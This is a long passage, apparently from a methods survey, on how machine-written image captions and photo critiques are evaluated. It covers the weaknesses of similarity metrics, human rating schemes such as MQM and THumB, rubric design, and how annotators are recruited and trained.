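Liu and Shu attribute the rise in similarity with comment length to the geometry of the embeddings. The vectors of longer comments lie closer to one direction that all the vectors share, so any two long comments look more alike. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025), however, found no component of its model's vectors that correlated strongly with text length over 4,410 examples, and it concludes that length alone is unlikely to change the cosine much. The two papers need not conflict, because Liu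 and Shu found large effects for two models and almost none for a third. Researchers therefore need to check how much length affects the scores from the model they use.

Liu and Shu also describe a test that other studies could copy. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length and repeated their analysis. The random comments reproduced 81 per cent of a supposed difference in how conservative and liberal users' writing had changed, so length accounted for most of that difference. A study of image descriptions could replace each description with a random one of similar length written for another image. If system A still outscores system B after the swap, its lead does not come from describing the images better.

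### Overlap that does not come from the picture

A critique can resemble the references even if its writer never saw the photograph. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on 500 posts by giving each model the correct title and text with the right photograph, one from another post, or none.

Giving models the right photograph raised the cosine similarity by an average of 0.104 compared with giving them the wrong one, but by only about 0.03 compared with giving them none. Critiques written without a photograph scored between 0.541 and 0.608, and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B scored slightly higher without the photograph under all three prompts in the test. The stronger models gained more from the photograph, up to 0.094 for Kimi-K2.6, so the score does partly reflect use of the image.

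Giving the models the wrong photograph lowered similarity scores more than giving them none, presumably because they described things that were not in the right one. A study that only swapped photographs would therefore underestimate how much similarity comes from sources other than the photograph.

The photographer's text is one such source. If the title mentions a monarch butterfly, the model and the human commenters will all write about a butterfly. Removing the photograph doesn't separate this effect from a general critiquing style, in which every answer praises the light and suggests a tighter crop. To isolate style, a researcher could score the same stock critique for every photograph. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) used this kind of control in research on turning brain recordings into text. Fixed outputs that ignored the recordings got fairly high BERTScores, although nearly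 all their words were wrong. The paper's explanation is that short, common phrases are plausible almost anywhere.

The models' critiques in the photo study were thorough, and a critique that covers every topic will have something in common with almost any reference. Ghiasvand and colleagues searched the critiques using lists of words connected with seven topics. They found composition in 48 per cent of human critiques and in more than 97 per cent of those by every model. They found mood in about 11 per cent of human critiques and in 61 to 83 per cent of the models'. The word lists exaggerate the gap because they miss plain remarks such as "It is a bit tight on the left side". In a smaller sample, the word lists found mood in 13 per cent of human critiques and a language model found it in 49 per cent, but the language model still found mood more often in the models' critiques.

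Names can have a large effect on embedding scores. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, compared three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second changes only his name, to Jelani, and in the third Alejandro hunts the bird and eats it. Thirteen of 14 embedding models gave the first and third stories a higher cosine similarity than the first and second. Manchanda and Shivaswamy also made 20 copies of each film summary in a set, changing only the names of people and countries. The average cosine similarity between copies was 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model. A caption that copies a name from its prompt could therefore score higher without describing anything. A simple way to measure this gain is to remove names from both texts before scoring them.

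### Small edits that reverse the meaning

ROUGE-L can score a false caption higher than an accurate one. With the reference "a nurse vaccinates a boy", the false caption "a boy vaccinates a nurse" scores 0.6, because "a", "vaccinates" and "a" appear in the same order in both. The accurate caption "the boy gets an injection from a nurse" scores 0.31.

Researchers can produce such false captions in bulk. *Sentence Smith* (2025) makes edits to a diagram of a sentence's meaning, such as negating a statement, swapping who does what to whom, or replacing a word with its opposite, and then turns the diagram back into text. *BEiTScore* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rewrite captions so that only the spatial relations or the roles are wrong. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) adds errors in rounds, each starting from the previous round's output, so a good metric should give a lower score after each round.

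Similarity scores often fall very little when changing a few words makes a text false. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) used GPT-4o to change a few words in every sentence of a set of reference summaries so that each sentence became false. ROUGE-L and BERTScore, measured against the original summaries, dropped only slightly.

In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) tested how evaluation scores respond to rewording and to errors in chest scan reports. When a language model was told to rephrase machine-written reports but keep their medical content, BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore shifted by between 1 and 49 per cent. When it put multiple errors into the reference reports, mostly by negating findings or confusing left and right, BERTScore fell by only 0.02, while GREEN, a score based on a model that identifies clinical errors, fell by 0.61.

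These percentages exaggerate the contrast. The rephrased reports started from lower scores than the reference reports, which began with a perfect match, so the same absolute change is a larger percentage of a rephrased report's score. If the BERTScores are raw, rescaling them with a baseline of 0.85 would also turn a fall of 0.02 into one of about 0.13. Sharma and colleagues did not independently check that the rewrites changed only what they should. Even so, a fall of 0.13 would be small for a medical report with multiple errors.

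Whole-text embeddings also handle negation poorly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long sentence about research grants in which "may be available" becomes "may very well be available". The cosine between these two versions is 0.96, but the cosine between one version and its negation is higher, at 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, shows that the usual comparison behind the claim that embeddings ignore negation is unfair. People reverse a statement by changing a word or two, as in "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug", but they change most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's material, reversals shared about 72 per cent of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements about 6 per cent. Reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 cases in this comparison.

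Frias then built a set of 80 pairs in which reversals and restatements overlapped equally in wording with the original. In this set, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. For the two best embedding models, a restatement scored higher than a reversal with similar wording 79 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test had only ten pairs in each category. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) supports the finding using models that embed images and text together. Adding "not" to a concept shifts its vector in a fairly consistent direction, so the vectors do encode negation, but an ordinary similarity comparison makes poor use of that information.

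Similarity scores can depart from human judgement because models and people describe the same picture in different words, and a false description may happen to use the reference's words. In the photo study, a photographer asked about a blurry street scene at night, and human commenters explained what had gone wrong with the aperture and the composition. InternVL3-8B's critique described the same blur as "intentional" and the photo as sharp and strongly composed. The critiques share much of their vocabulary but reach opposite conclusions.

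### Similarity and usefulness

Even a score that measured similarity in substance perfectly might not measure which critique is better, because a critique can be unlike all three references and more helpful than any of them.

Ghiasvand and colleagues put both questions to four LLM judges: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Each judge saw 600 pairs of critiques, with one human critique and one model critique per pair, covering six models on each of 100 posts. The judges largely agreed about similarity, with any two of them within one point of each other on 98 per cent of pairs. They rated only 13 per cent of pairs as mostly similar or better. On the 150 pairs that people also rated, the judges' rank correlations with the annotators were 0.53 to 0.58, higher than the 0.43 between annotators. This doesn't make the judges better than people, because two inconsistent raters can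 each correlate more strongly with a steady third rater than with each other.

The judges disagreed about which critique would be more useful to the photographer. Overall, GPT-4o chose the model's critique over the human's in 88.7 per cent of pairs, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 51.3 per cent. The gap was wider for InternVL3-8B's critiques, at 81 and 9 per cent. Some of the preference for the models was due to length, since asking them for 30 to 60 words lowered the share of pairs they won by 6 to 19 percentage points, depending on the judge. All four judges still preferred Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 to the human commenters in most pairs.

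No people answered the usefulness question, so the study can't show which judge is right about the small models. But similarity scores can differ widely from any of the judges' preferences. On average, the four judges chose Kimi-K2.6 over the human critique in 92 per cent of pairs, yet it has the lowest BLEURT score of the nine models. The two small models that the judges chose only about a third of the time have the highest BLEURT scores.

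### Where similarity scores work better

The most obvious argument for similarity scores is that they take far less work than human ratings. Across all its models and prompts, the photo study scored more than 200,000 critiques automatically, while its annotators rated 150 pairs. Automatic scoring let the study repeat the whole comparison for every change of prompt, which is how it found the effect of length. The average scores are also stable. For the human ROUGE-L baseline, the 95 per cent confidence interval over photographs is only 0.145 to 0.150. This stability doesn't show that the scores are valid, but it makes them good at detecting that a system's output has changed in some way.

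Similarity to a reference should be more informative when correct answers vary less. Chitale and colleagues measured this variation for six tasks by comparing the embeddings of several references for the same input. On their scale, 0 means the references are identical in meaning and 1 means they differ as much as random texts from the same task. Translation, BLEU's original task, scores 0.15, image captioning 0.62 and dialogue 0.92. Length and style may affect these values too, because the measure uses cosine similarity. Within captioning, *CapArena* (2025) found that traditional scores that agreed closely with human judgements on short captions departed from people's preferences on detailed ones.

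Even when a question has few correct answers, a correct reply can score poorly if its format differs from the reference. If the reference answer to a factual question is "Paris", the reply "The capital of France is the city of Paris" has a ROUGE-L of only 0.2. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined the common practice of treating any answer below 0.3 as false. Three annotators checked 200 answers and found that only 40 per cent of those ROUGE-L marked as false were actually false. The researchers had deliberately included many cases where ROUGE-L and an LLM judge disagreed, so the error rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Showing the models a few example answers in the right format improved agreement between ROUGE-L and the LLM judge.

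Using more references reduces the penalty for valid content that a single reference lacks, as Vedantam and colleagues showed in a test on short captions. It does much less to lower the scores of captions that reverse a reference's meaning, because a false caption that nearly copies one reference still gets a high score for its best match.

Similarity scores can still show large differences between systems despite these problems. *Comparing Visual Reasoning in Humans and AI* (Murlidaran, Wang and Eckstein, 2021) used rescaled BERTScore to compare people with OSCAR, then a leading captioning model. On everyday photographs from COCO, OSCAR's captions were closer to the human ones (0.42) than the human ones were to each other (0.35). On 500 film stills of complicated social situations, OSCAR scored 0.21 and people scored 0.36. This is good evidence that OSCAR struggled with the film stills, because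 its score halved while the human baseline barely changed. Its higher score on the photographs doesn't show that it described them better than people did.

Murlidaran and colleagues also covered a third of the picture in 46 of the stills and collected new descriptions from people and OSCAR. The new human descriptions had an average BERTScore of 0.27 against other people's descriptions of the full scenes, while OSCAR's new captions averaged 0.42 against its own earlier ones. They conclude that covering part of the picture affected OSCAR less, but the two scores have different baselines. An unchanged OSCAR caption would score 1, whereas two people describing the same full scene score only about 0.36. Relative to these baselines, the human score fell by about a quarter and OSCAR's by more than half.

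Another result from the same experiment doesn't depend on the starting point. When the researchers split the human participants into two groups, the descriptions changed most on largely the same images in both groups, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between OSCAR and people was 0.045. The BERTScore results were this consistent between the human groups when each human figure averaged dozens of comparisons per image.

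## How rating criteria are written and adapted

People can rate a description without a reference, but their ratings depend on the question. If researchers ask only how good the three vaccination captions are, one annotator may rate the third highly because it is vivid, and another may rate it poorly because it includes an invented stethoscope. Criteria limit each question to one quality. Mei and colleagues found that only about half of the papers they surveyed give a reason for their criteria.

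### One score or several

A single overall score is quick to collect, but two annotators who both give a caption 3 out of 5 may have opposite complaints. Rating each quality separately shows what each annotator objected to, provided that they judge the qualities independently.

Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, warn of the *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression influences the rating of each quality. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe statements that are easy to process, so a false but fluent caption may get too high a rating for accuracy.

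In *Social Caption* (2026), people rated nine models on six five-point criteria, including scene details, key individuals and adherence to the prompt. The models' overall averages range from 1.5 to 4.1, but no model's six criterion averages are more than 0.54 apart. A halo effect could produce this pattern, but good models may also just be good at everything. Researchers have to compare scores item by item to distinguish these explanations, because scores on two criteria can differ on every item and still have the same average. For example, if half of a model's captions score 5 for accuracy and 1 for coverage, and the other half score the reverse, both averages are 3.

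Elangovan and colleagues recommend replacing broad ratings of accuracy and completeness with checks on single facts. For completeness, researchers split a reference into facts, annotators say whether the description contains each one, and a program adds up the answers. "Does it say that the boy is laughing?" leaves less room for a general impression than "How complete is it, from 1 to 5?" But the evaluation then depends on a reference again, so correct details that the reference omits don't count. The list of facts also can't measure qualities of the whole text, such as coherence.

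### Scale points, anchors and comparisons

*AesCanvas* used a yes-or-no answer for each criterion, *VELA* used a five-point scale, and WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, has used a scale from 0 to 100. A finer scale can record smaller differences, but only if annotators perceive them consistently. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommender systems in which 65 per cent of users changed a rating when they rated the same item again soon afterwards. Other studies in that field found that ratings near the ends of a scale were more consistent than those in the middle.

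*Anchors* are descriptions attached to points on a scale. *The Internet Archive Music Dataset* (2026) had volunteers rate machine-written music captions on a continuous scale from 1 to 5, after practising on five good captions from another dataset. The anchors for correctness were "incorrect", "mostly incorrect", "somewhat correct", "mostly correct" and "correct". These put the points in order, but two careful people could still disagree about how many errors "mostly correct" allows. Naming the kinds of error that lower the score leaves annotators less to interpret.

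Asking annotators to compare captions avoids having to define what each score means. *CapArena* first tried scoring detailed captions from 1 to 5, then switched to showing annotators two captions and asking which was better. Comparisons can also use separate criteria, as in *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025), where annotators chose the better caption once for accuracy and once for coverage. Elangovan and colleagues cite evidence that people make such choices more consistently than they give ratings. However, a comparison of two bad captions still produces a winner. Comparing every pair also takes more judgements, since five systems make ten pairs for each image but need only five ratings.

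### Turning marked errors into a score

Under *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), a framework for judging translations, annotators highlight each error and label its category and severity, and a program then computes the score. An annotator who only gives a text 3 out of 5 does not have to record what is wrong with it.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted MQM for general use. Their main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale, which covers matters such as currency formats. Accuracy errors include additions, omissions and mistranslations, which *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) defines as content absent from the source, content missing from the translation, and content that misrepresents the source. A major error is a real mistake, a minor one is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral one is only the annotator's opinion.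 These are the weights:

| Type of error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled for annotators to mark single errors ("non-translation") | 25 |
| Other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

If $w_{jk}$ is the weight of the $k$-th error that annotator $j$ marks, and $K_j$ is the number of errors that annotator marks, the score of a segment with $J$ annotators is

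$$\text{MQM}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k=1}^{K_j}w_{jk}.$$

Annotators mark at most the five worst errors in a segment, which is usually a sentence, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. Suppose one annotator marks a major mistranslation and a minor awkward phrase, for a score of 6. A second marks the same mistranslation as minor and also marks a missing comma, for a score of 1.1. The average is 3.55. Most of the gap between the two scores comes from how the annotators classified an error they both noticed.

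Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. That is a sensible way to choose the weight, but it doesn't show that a major error harms readers as much as five minor ones.

The same study compared MQM with a direct rating from 0 to 6, using separate groups of professional translators. The two methods mostly agreed on the order of the systems, but their scores for single segments had a correlation of only about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM separates close systems better, citing two Chinese-to-English systems that are 0.04 apart on the ratings and 0.29 apart on MQM. However, the machine systems as a group span only 0.14 points on the ratings and 0.82 on MQM, so the gap is about a third of the range either way. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) offers better evidence,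 because direct ratings there put many systems into a single cluster, while MQM distinguished more of them.

Omissions are the main obstacle to using MQM for picture descriptions. The stethoscope caption contains one major error and would receive a penalty of 5. "A child is getting an injection" contains no false statement. Its penalty would be 0 if annotators ignored omissions, and 10 if they counted leaving out the nurse and the boy's laughter as two major errors. Annotators can check a translation against its source for missing content, but they have no complete list of what a picture contains, so they need a rule for what a description should mention.

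### THumB: precision, recall and penalties

By 2021, people ranked only 250th on the leaderboard for the COCO photographs, which orders captioning systems by CIDEr. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, tested this apparent defeat with a rating scheme called THumB, short for Transparent Human Benchmark. It has two main criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. *Precision* ($P$) is how accurate the caption is, and *recall* ($R$) is how much of the salient information in the image it covers. Annotators average the two and subtract penalties for problems with fluency ($F$), conciseness ($C$) and inclusive language ($I$):

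$$\text{Total}=\frac{P+R}{2}-(F+C+I).$$

One photograph shows an otter on sand with two frisbees, one pink and one yellow. Three models' captions received these scores:

| Caption | Total | Precision | Recall | Fluency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground." | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| "A otter is laying on the sand next to two frisbees." | 4.4 | 5 | 4 | 0.1 |
| "A small animal laying on a rock with three frisbees." | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

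The second caption is accurate, but it loses a point of recall for leaving out the frisbees' colours and a tenth of a point for the grammatical error in "A otter". The third caption loses precision because it gives the wrong number of frisbees. "Small animal" is true, so it doesn't lower precision, but it lowers recall because it is less informative than "otter".

The first caption has the wrong animal and the wrong number of frisbees, but its recall is higher than the third's because annotators correct any errors already counted under precision before they score recall. They treat the caption as if it read "an otter playing with two frisbees on the ground", which lacks only the colours.

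Kasai and colleagues take points off precision but not recall when a caption misidentifies an object, so that vague captions do not beat informative ones. "There is something on something" gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall, an average of 3. "A dog on the beach with two pink and yellow frisbees" names the wrong animal and gets 3 and 5, an average of 4. If the mistake also took two points off recall, the captions would tie. The rule does not cover wholly invented objects, such as a table where there is none, because they correspond to nothing in the image.

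Other schemes use precision and recall without this rule. In *CAPability* (2025), precision is the share of the elements mentioned in a caption that are described correctly, and recall is the share of all elements that are described correctly. If a caption gets six of ten elements right, gets two wrong and omits two, its precision is 6/8 and its recall is 6/10. Correcting the two errors first, as in THumB, would raise recall to 8/10. SPICE also counts a wrong noun twice, as with the sofa caption.

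In THumB, annotators give a precision score of 4 for relatively minor problems, such as "pink" instead of "red", or for a detail that the image neither contradicts nor confirms. For recall, they consider what picture a reader would imagine from the caption. The score falls as the caption fits more pictures that differ greatly from the real one.

Most penalties are small. The penalty is 0.1 for an error that software could easily correct and 0.5 or more for a broken or ambiguous sentence. The penalty is 0.5 for needless repetition and detail, 0.5 for a subjective remark about a person's appearance, and 2 for worse remarks.

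Kasai and colleagues applied the scheme to 500 COCO photographs, each with one human caption and four captions from different models. Human captions had an average rating of 4.56, compared with 4.25 for the best model, VinVL-large. They scored 0.28 higher than the model's captions on precision and 0.38 higher on recall. But the model scored higher on CIDEr, with 141.8 compared with 111.5 for the human captions (both multiplied by 100, as is customary).

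A photograph of a burst fire hydrant helps explain the reversal. Only the human caption mentions the rainbow in the spray. That caption gets 5 for recall, while the two machine captions get 3 each, but its CIDEr score is the lowest of the three. VinVL's training had also directly raised its CIDEr score.

Human captions lead whether or not precision and recall are given equal weight. They were best or joint best on both for 327 of the 500 images, compared with 180 for VinVL-large. However, Kasai and colleagues found careless human captions in the collection, and for 13 per cent of the images they replaced one that would have scored below 4. They did not replace any model captions. To account for the whole gap of 0.31, the replacements would have had to score 2.4 points more on average than the captions they replaced. That seems unlikely, but the true gap is probably smaller than 0.31.

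Four of the researchers did all the rating, with the captions shuffled so that they did not know which system had written each one. Their reported agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall. These figures don't measure how often two people working separately would have given the same scores, because the second annotator saw the first's scores and changed them where necessary. A second annotator who accepted every score, including doubtful ones, would produce a kappa of 1. The second annotator's check may still have caught mistakes.

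### Fitting a scheme to new material

THumB's designers changed how it scores fluency during a trial on 250 captions. They first used a scale from 1 to 5, but modern models wrote so fluently that nearly every caption scored high. A criterion like that adds almost the same amount to every system's total and pushes the totals closer together. The designers made fluency a penalty instead, and it averaged only about 0.01 in the main study. Human captions had the largest average penalty of the five systems, at 0.019, so making fluency a third equal criterion would have done little except slightly reduce the human lead.

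A criterion can also stop making sense when the input changes. *VCap* (2026) uses a model to score captions of whole videos for correctness, completeness and "reasonability", which concerns how the caption divides the video into segments. A single segment has no such division, so for segments *VCap* replaces that criterion with text quality. Freitag and colleagues' pilot added "non-translation" to MQM for hopelessly garbled output. *HiMATE* (2025), which uses teams of AI agents to judge translations, drops that category but otherwise keeps similar weights.

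The coverage criterion usually needs the most rewriting, because the important information in a photograph differs from that in a song. *The Internet Archive Music Dataset* defines a complete caption as one that includes the genre, mood and instruments in the audio. Annotators then know what to listen for, but a caption that ignored the lyrics could count as complete.

*Soundscape Captioning using Sound Affective Quality Network and Large Language Model* (Hou, Ren and colleagues, 2024) adapts THumB to recordings of places such as parks and streets. It keeps precision and recall, including the phrase "objects, attributes, relations" in the definition of recall, but replaces the penalty for non-inclusive language with one for "irrelevance", meaning details that are not in the soundscape. Precision already covers such details, so the same error can be penalized twice. If an invented birdsong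 lowers precision by two points, the average of precision and recall falls by one, and an irrelevance penalty of one doubles the loss. Kasai and colleagues wrote their correction rule to prevent similar double counting between precision and recall.

Hou and colleagues' results also show that salience is hard to define for sound. Sixteen experts rated two captions for each of 60 recordings, one by the system and one by a soundscape specialist. For one motorway recording, the specialist mentioned a very quiet siren and the system did not. The system's caption scored 2.12 points higher, its largest lead over a specialist on the recordings from outside datasets. Some experts said they could not hear the siren, so a correct detail would have seemed invented to them. Raters would need instructions on whether a sound counts if most listeners miss it.

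A pilot can reveal such problems before the main study. Elangovan and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure that Pradhan and colleagues proposed in 2022. Annotators first look for items that the instructions leave ambiguous. For the question "Is there a dog in this image?", these could include a toy dog, a wolf, or a dog that is only partly visible. Some of these items are then labeled and added to the instructions as examples before the main annotation begins. Researchers can also have several experts rate a small set independently and revise the instructions if agreement is low.

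More detailed wording seems to help people understand a criterion. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) compared short and detailed definitions of the same qualities. With detailed definitions, people's judgements were more consistent and matched the researchers' expectations 94.4 per cent of the time, the highest rate for any type of definition. But Elangovan and colleagues point out that instructions annotators can't remember slow them down and lower agreement. High agreement after a pilot may also mean only that annotators have learned the same arbitrary rule.

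### Generic and specific rubrics

A *rubric* is a set of criteria with rules for scoring them. *Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026) compared one generic rubric with 15 specific ones. It studied models that write code to recreate an image, so annotators judged pictures rather than descriptions, but the problem of adapting criteria is similar. The images came from 15 datasets and included charts, molecules, circuits and scanned documents.

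The generic rubric has four equally weighted criteria: core information, structure and layout, text and annotations, and visual completeness. Each specific rubric also has four criteria, but with different weights. For molecules, the criteria are structure (40 per cent), chemical symbols (30), bonds (20) and readability (10). The specific rubrics also have *caps*, which limit the final score when something essential is wrong. A drawing that scores 3 for structure and 5 for everything else has a weighted average of 4.2, but its final score can't exceed 2.5 if the molecule is wrong.

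Two LLM judges applied the rubrics. Four people separately gave each of 180 recreations a single score from 0 to 5, without using either rubric. This table shows how well the judges' scores correlated with the average human score:

| Judge | Rubric | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Generic | 0.785 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Specific, without caps | 0.817 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Specific, with caps | 0.836 | 0.826 |
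| Kimi-K2.6 | Generic | 0.807 | 0.820 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Specific, without caps | 0.832 | 0.836 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Specific, with caps | 0.849 | 0.861 |

The complete specific rubrics do best for both judges, but part of the gain comes from the caps. Without caps, the specific rubrics give Qwen a lower Spearman correlation than the generic rubric does. Adding caps to the generic rubric might have closed some of the gap, but the researchers did not test this. Giving all four specific criteria equal weight lowered the Pearson correlations by only 0.001 and 0.005.

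Caps could help in any scheme that averages criteria. In THumB, a caption with perfect recall and a precision of 1 gets 3, the same as an accurate caption that covers almost nothing. Capping the scores of captions with very low precision would separate the two. Only the LLM judges used the specific rubrics, so the experiment does not show that people rate more accurately with them.

*PerceptionRubrics* (2026) gives each image its own pass-or-fail checks, divided into critical and finer ones, and an LLM judge applies them to captions. If a check requires a red car, both "a blue car" and "a car is parked" fail. This makes scoring simple, but it counts errors and omissions as the same fault, whereas THumB was designed to separate them.

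### One name for different qualities

In 2020, Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 165 papers on text generation. As *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports, they found 204 dimensions of quality and mapped them to 71 distinct criteria. Of the 478 evaluation questions in those papers, 279 came without a definition of the criterion, and 98 did not name it. For 311, the papers did not give the exact wording shown to annotators.

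Papers about descriptions use "relevance" to mean different things. *VELA* uses it to mean that the details in a caption are right. *Multi Sentence Description of Complex Manipulation Action Videos* (2023) similarly compares the description with what is in the video. In *Movie Description* (2016), annotators ranked sentences for relevance by whether they contained the more important events or objects. A caption that correctly gave the colour of a nurse's uniform and nothing else should do well under *VELA*'s definition and badly under *Movie Description*'s. A reader who compared relevance scores across these papers would be comparing accuracy with a kind of coverage.

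*Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) found that nearly half of the criteria called "fluency" in its survey were actually grammaticality or naturalness. A sentence can be grammatical without sounding natural, as in "The boy is in receipt of an injection."

A criterion's meaning can change even when a paper cites its source. *VCRScore* (2025), an automatic score, takes precision and recall from THumB and repeats THumB's definitions, but computes both by matching words. Precision is the number of matches divided by the caption's length, and recall is the number of matches divided by the size of a pool of words from the references and from object detectors. A caption that says "otter" when the pool contains only "animal" would lose a match on both measures, although a THumB annotator would prefer "otter".

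*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for documenting rating studies, has three questions that help show whether two criteria are the same. The first is what type of quality annotators judge, such as correctness. The second is whether they judge the text's form, its content or both. The third is whether they judge the text by itself, against the input, or against something external. Annotators in both *VELA* and *Movie Description* judge content against the input when they rate relevance, so the two relevance criteria differ only in the type of quality.

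### Checking a borrowed criterion

A definition may work less well when it is reused on new material. Kasai and colleagues wrote THumB for one-sentence captions. A 200-word description is much more likely to contain a small error, so most descriptions might get a 4 for precision whether they contained one small error or five. Only two captions lost points for conciseness in the original study, but conciseness would matter far more in longer descriptions.

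Salience can also depend on the annotators. For one THumB photograph, the caption "A table set for a traditional Thanksgiving dinner" gets 5 for recall, while a caption that mentions a turkey and other food gets 3. Kasai and colleagues note that this judgement is specific to North America. Annotators elsewhere could follow the same definition and reasonably give the second caption a higher score.

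Researchers can plant errors to test whether a criterion still measures what it is meant to. Periasami and colleagues took 71 recreations that both LLM judges had scored highly and added one error to each, aimed at a single criterion. The score for that criterion fell in 65 cases with Qwen as the judge and 68 with Kimi. Researchers could test human annotators by changing one colour in a description, which should lower the accuracy score but not the fluency score. If both fell, the annotators would not be rating the two criteria separately.

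Usefulness needs a different test because people can misjudge what helps them. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants preferred a two-level menu, even though they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. *Movie Description* asked crowd workers how helpful each sentence would be to a blind person trying to follow a film. A more direct test would be to give blind people the descriptions and ask them what happened in the film.

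## How several annotators are put to work

After writing their criteria, researchers have to decide who will apply them, what each annotator will see, and what to do when two annotators disagree. These choices can determine whether a study finds any difference between its systems.

### Recruiting annotators

Researchers can rate descriptions themselves, ask students or experts, or pay workers on a crowdsourcing platform. Mei and colleagues found that, among papers that gave some background on their annotators, 50 per cent used experts, 31 per cent used students and 13 per cent used their own authors. Authors know the criteria well but have a stake in the result.

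In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) compared crowd workers with English teachers as raters. They took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with one story by a person and one by GPT-2, an early language model, and cut every story to at most 150 words. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and three teachers rated each story from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers expected the human stories to score higher.

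| Annotators | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story only | Human (three separate days) | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, both kinds side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
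| | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories rated them about as highly as other workers rated the human-written stories. The teachers rated GPT-2's stories much lower on everything except grammar.

Expertise probably explains only part of this contrast. The same three teachers rated both kinds of story, a week apart, while each batch on the platform went to new workers who had nothing to compare it with. When workers rated both stories for a prompt side by side, GPT-2's stories scored lower than the human ones on coherence, relevance and likability, and the gap was about two-thirds as large as in the teachers' ratings. The teachers also did not always agree with each other more than the workers did. For the coherence of the human stories, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14 among both the teachers and the first day's workers. An average over 200 stories can separate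 two kinds of text even when single ratings are this noisy.

The teachers cost $187.50 per 200 stories and the workers $144, so using workers saved little. However, GPT-2's stories often drifted away from the prompt. Text from current models has fewer obvious faults, so teachers might find it harder to tell apart from human writing.

### Screening and training

Crowdsourcing platforms let researchers restrict a task to workers with a good record. When Karpinska and colleagues required an approval rate above 90 per cent and at least 1,000 approved tasks, the ratings of human stories were hardly more consistent. Workers' location had a larger effect. Under the same requirements, workers from English-speaking countries gave the stories an average coherence rating of 4.11 on the first day, compared with 3.45 from workers in other countries. Karpinska and colleagues recommend testing workers'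 English directly, which also avoids excluding fluent speakers who live elsewhere.

Annotators also need practice. The teachers said they had to read 10 to 20 stories before they settled on a steady standard, but most crowd workers rated only one or two. Researchers can give everyone practice items first and discard those ratings. Mei and colleagues spent three weeks training the people who read papers for their survey. The trainees answered questions about ten papers on their own, went through their answers with the lead researchers, and then tried five more papers.

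Such training seems to be rare. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, examined 28 published rating experiments in detail. None had a training session and only one had a practice session. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, found that papers mentioned training for 18.7 per cent of annotation tasks, though some researchers may have trained annotators without reporting it.

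A pilot of the criteria usually comes next, before the main study.

### What each annotator sees

Annotators should not know which system wrote a description, since they may expect more from a famous one. Hiding the names is easy, but annotators can still recognize a system if it always writes twice as much as the others or opens with the same phrase.

The order of presentation matters because what people see first influences their later judgments, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Elangovan and colleagues recommend shuffling the order of the items. In a comparison of two systems, researchers should also shuffle which one comes first on the screen. The teachers in the story experiment rated all the human stories before any of GPT-2's and said they had to readjust their scale for the second batch. The order may therefore explain part of the difference between the ratings of human and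 GPT-2 stories. Mixing the stories would have spread any change in the teachers' scale across both kinds.

Researchers then decide which annotators rate which outputs. Chitale and colleagues used two arrangements in one paper. All five annotators ranked the captions for every image. A separate task, ranking four systems' reviews of 50 scientific papers, was divided among 30 researchers, with three assigned to each paper. Dividing the work makes it possible to use busy experts, but it can be unfair to a system whose outputs happen to go to harsher annotators. Chitale and colleagues avoided this by having annotators rank all four systems' reviews of each paper they were assigned.

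Workers on an open platform choose how much to do, and a few may do most of the work. In the story experiments, a few workers rated more than half of the stories, so Karpinska and colleagues recommend limiting how many each person can rate.

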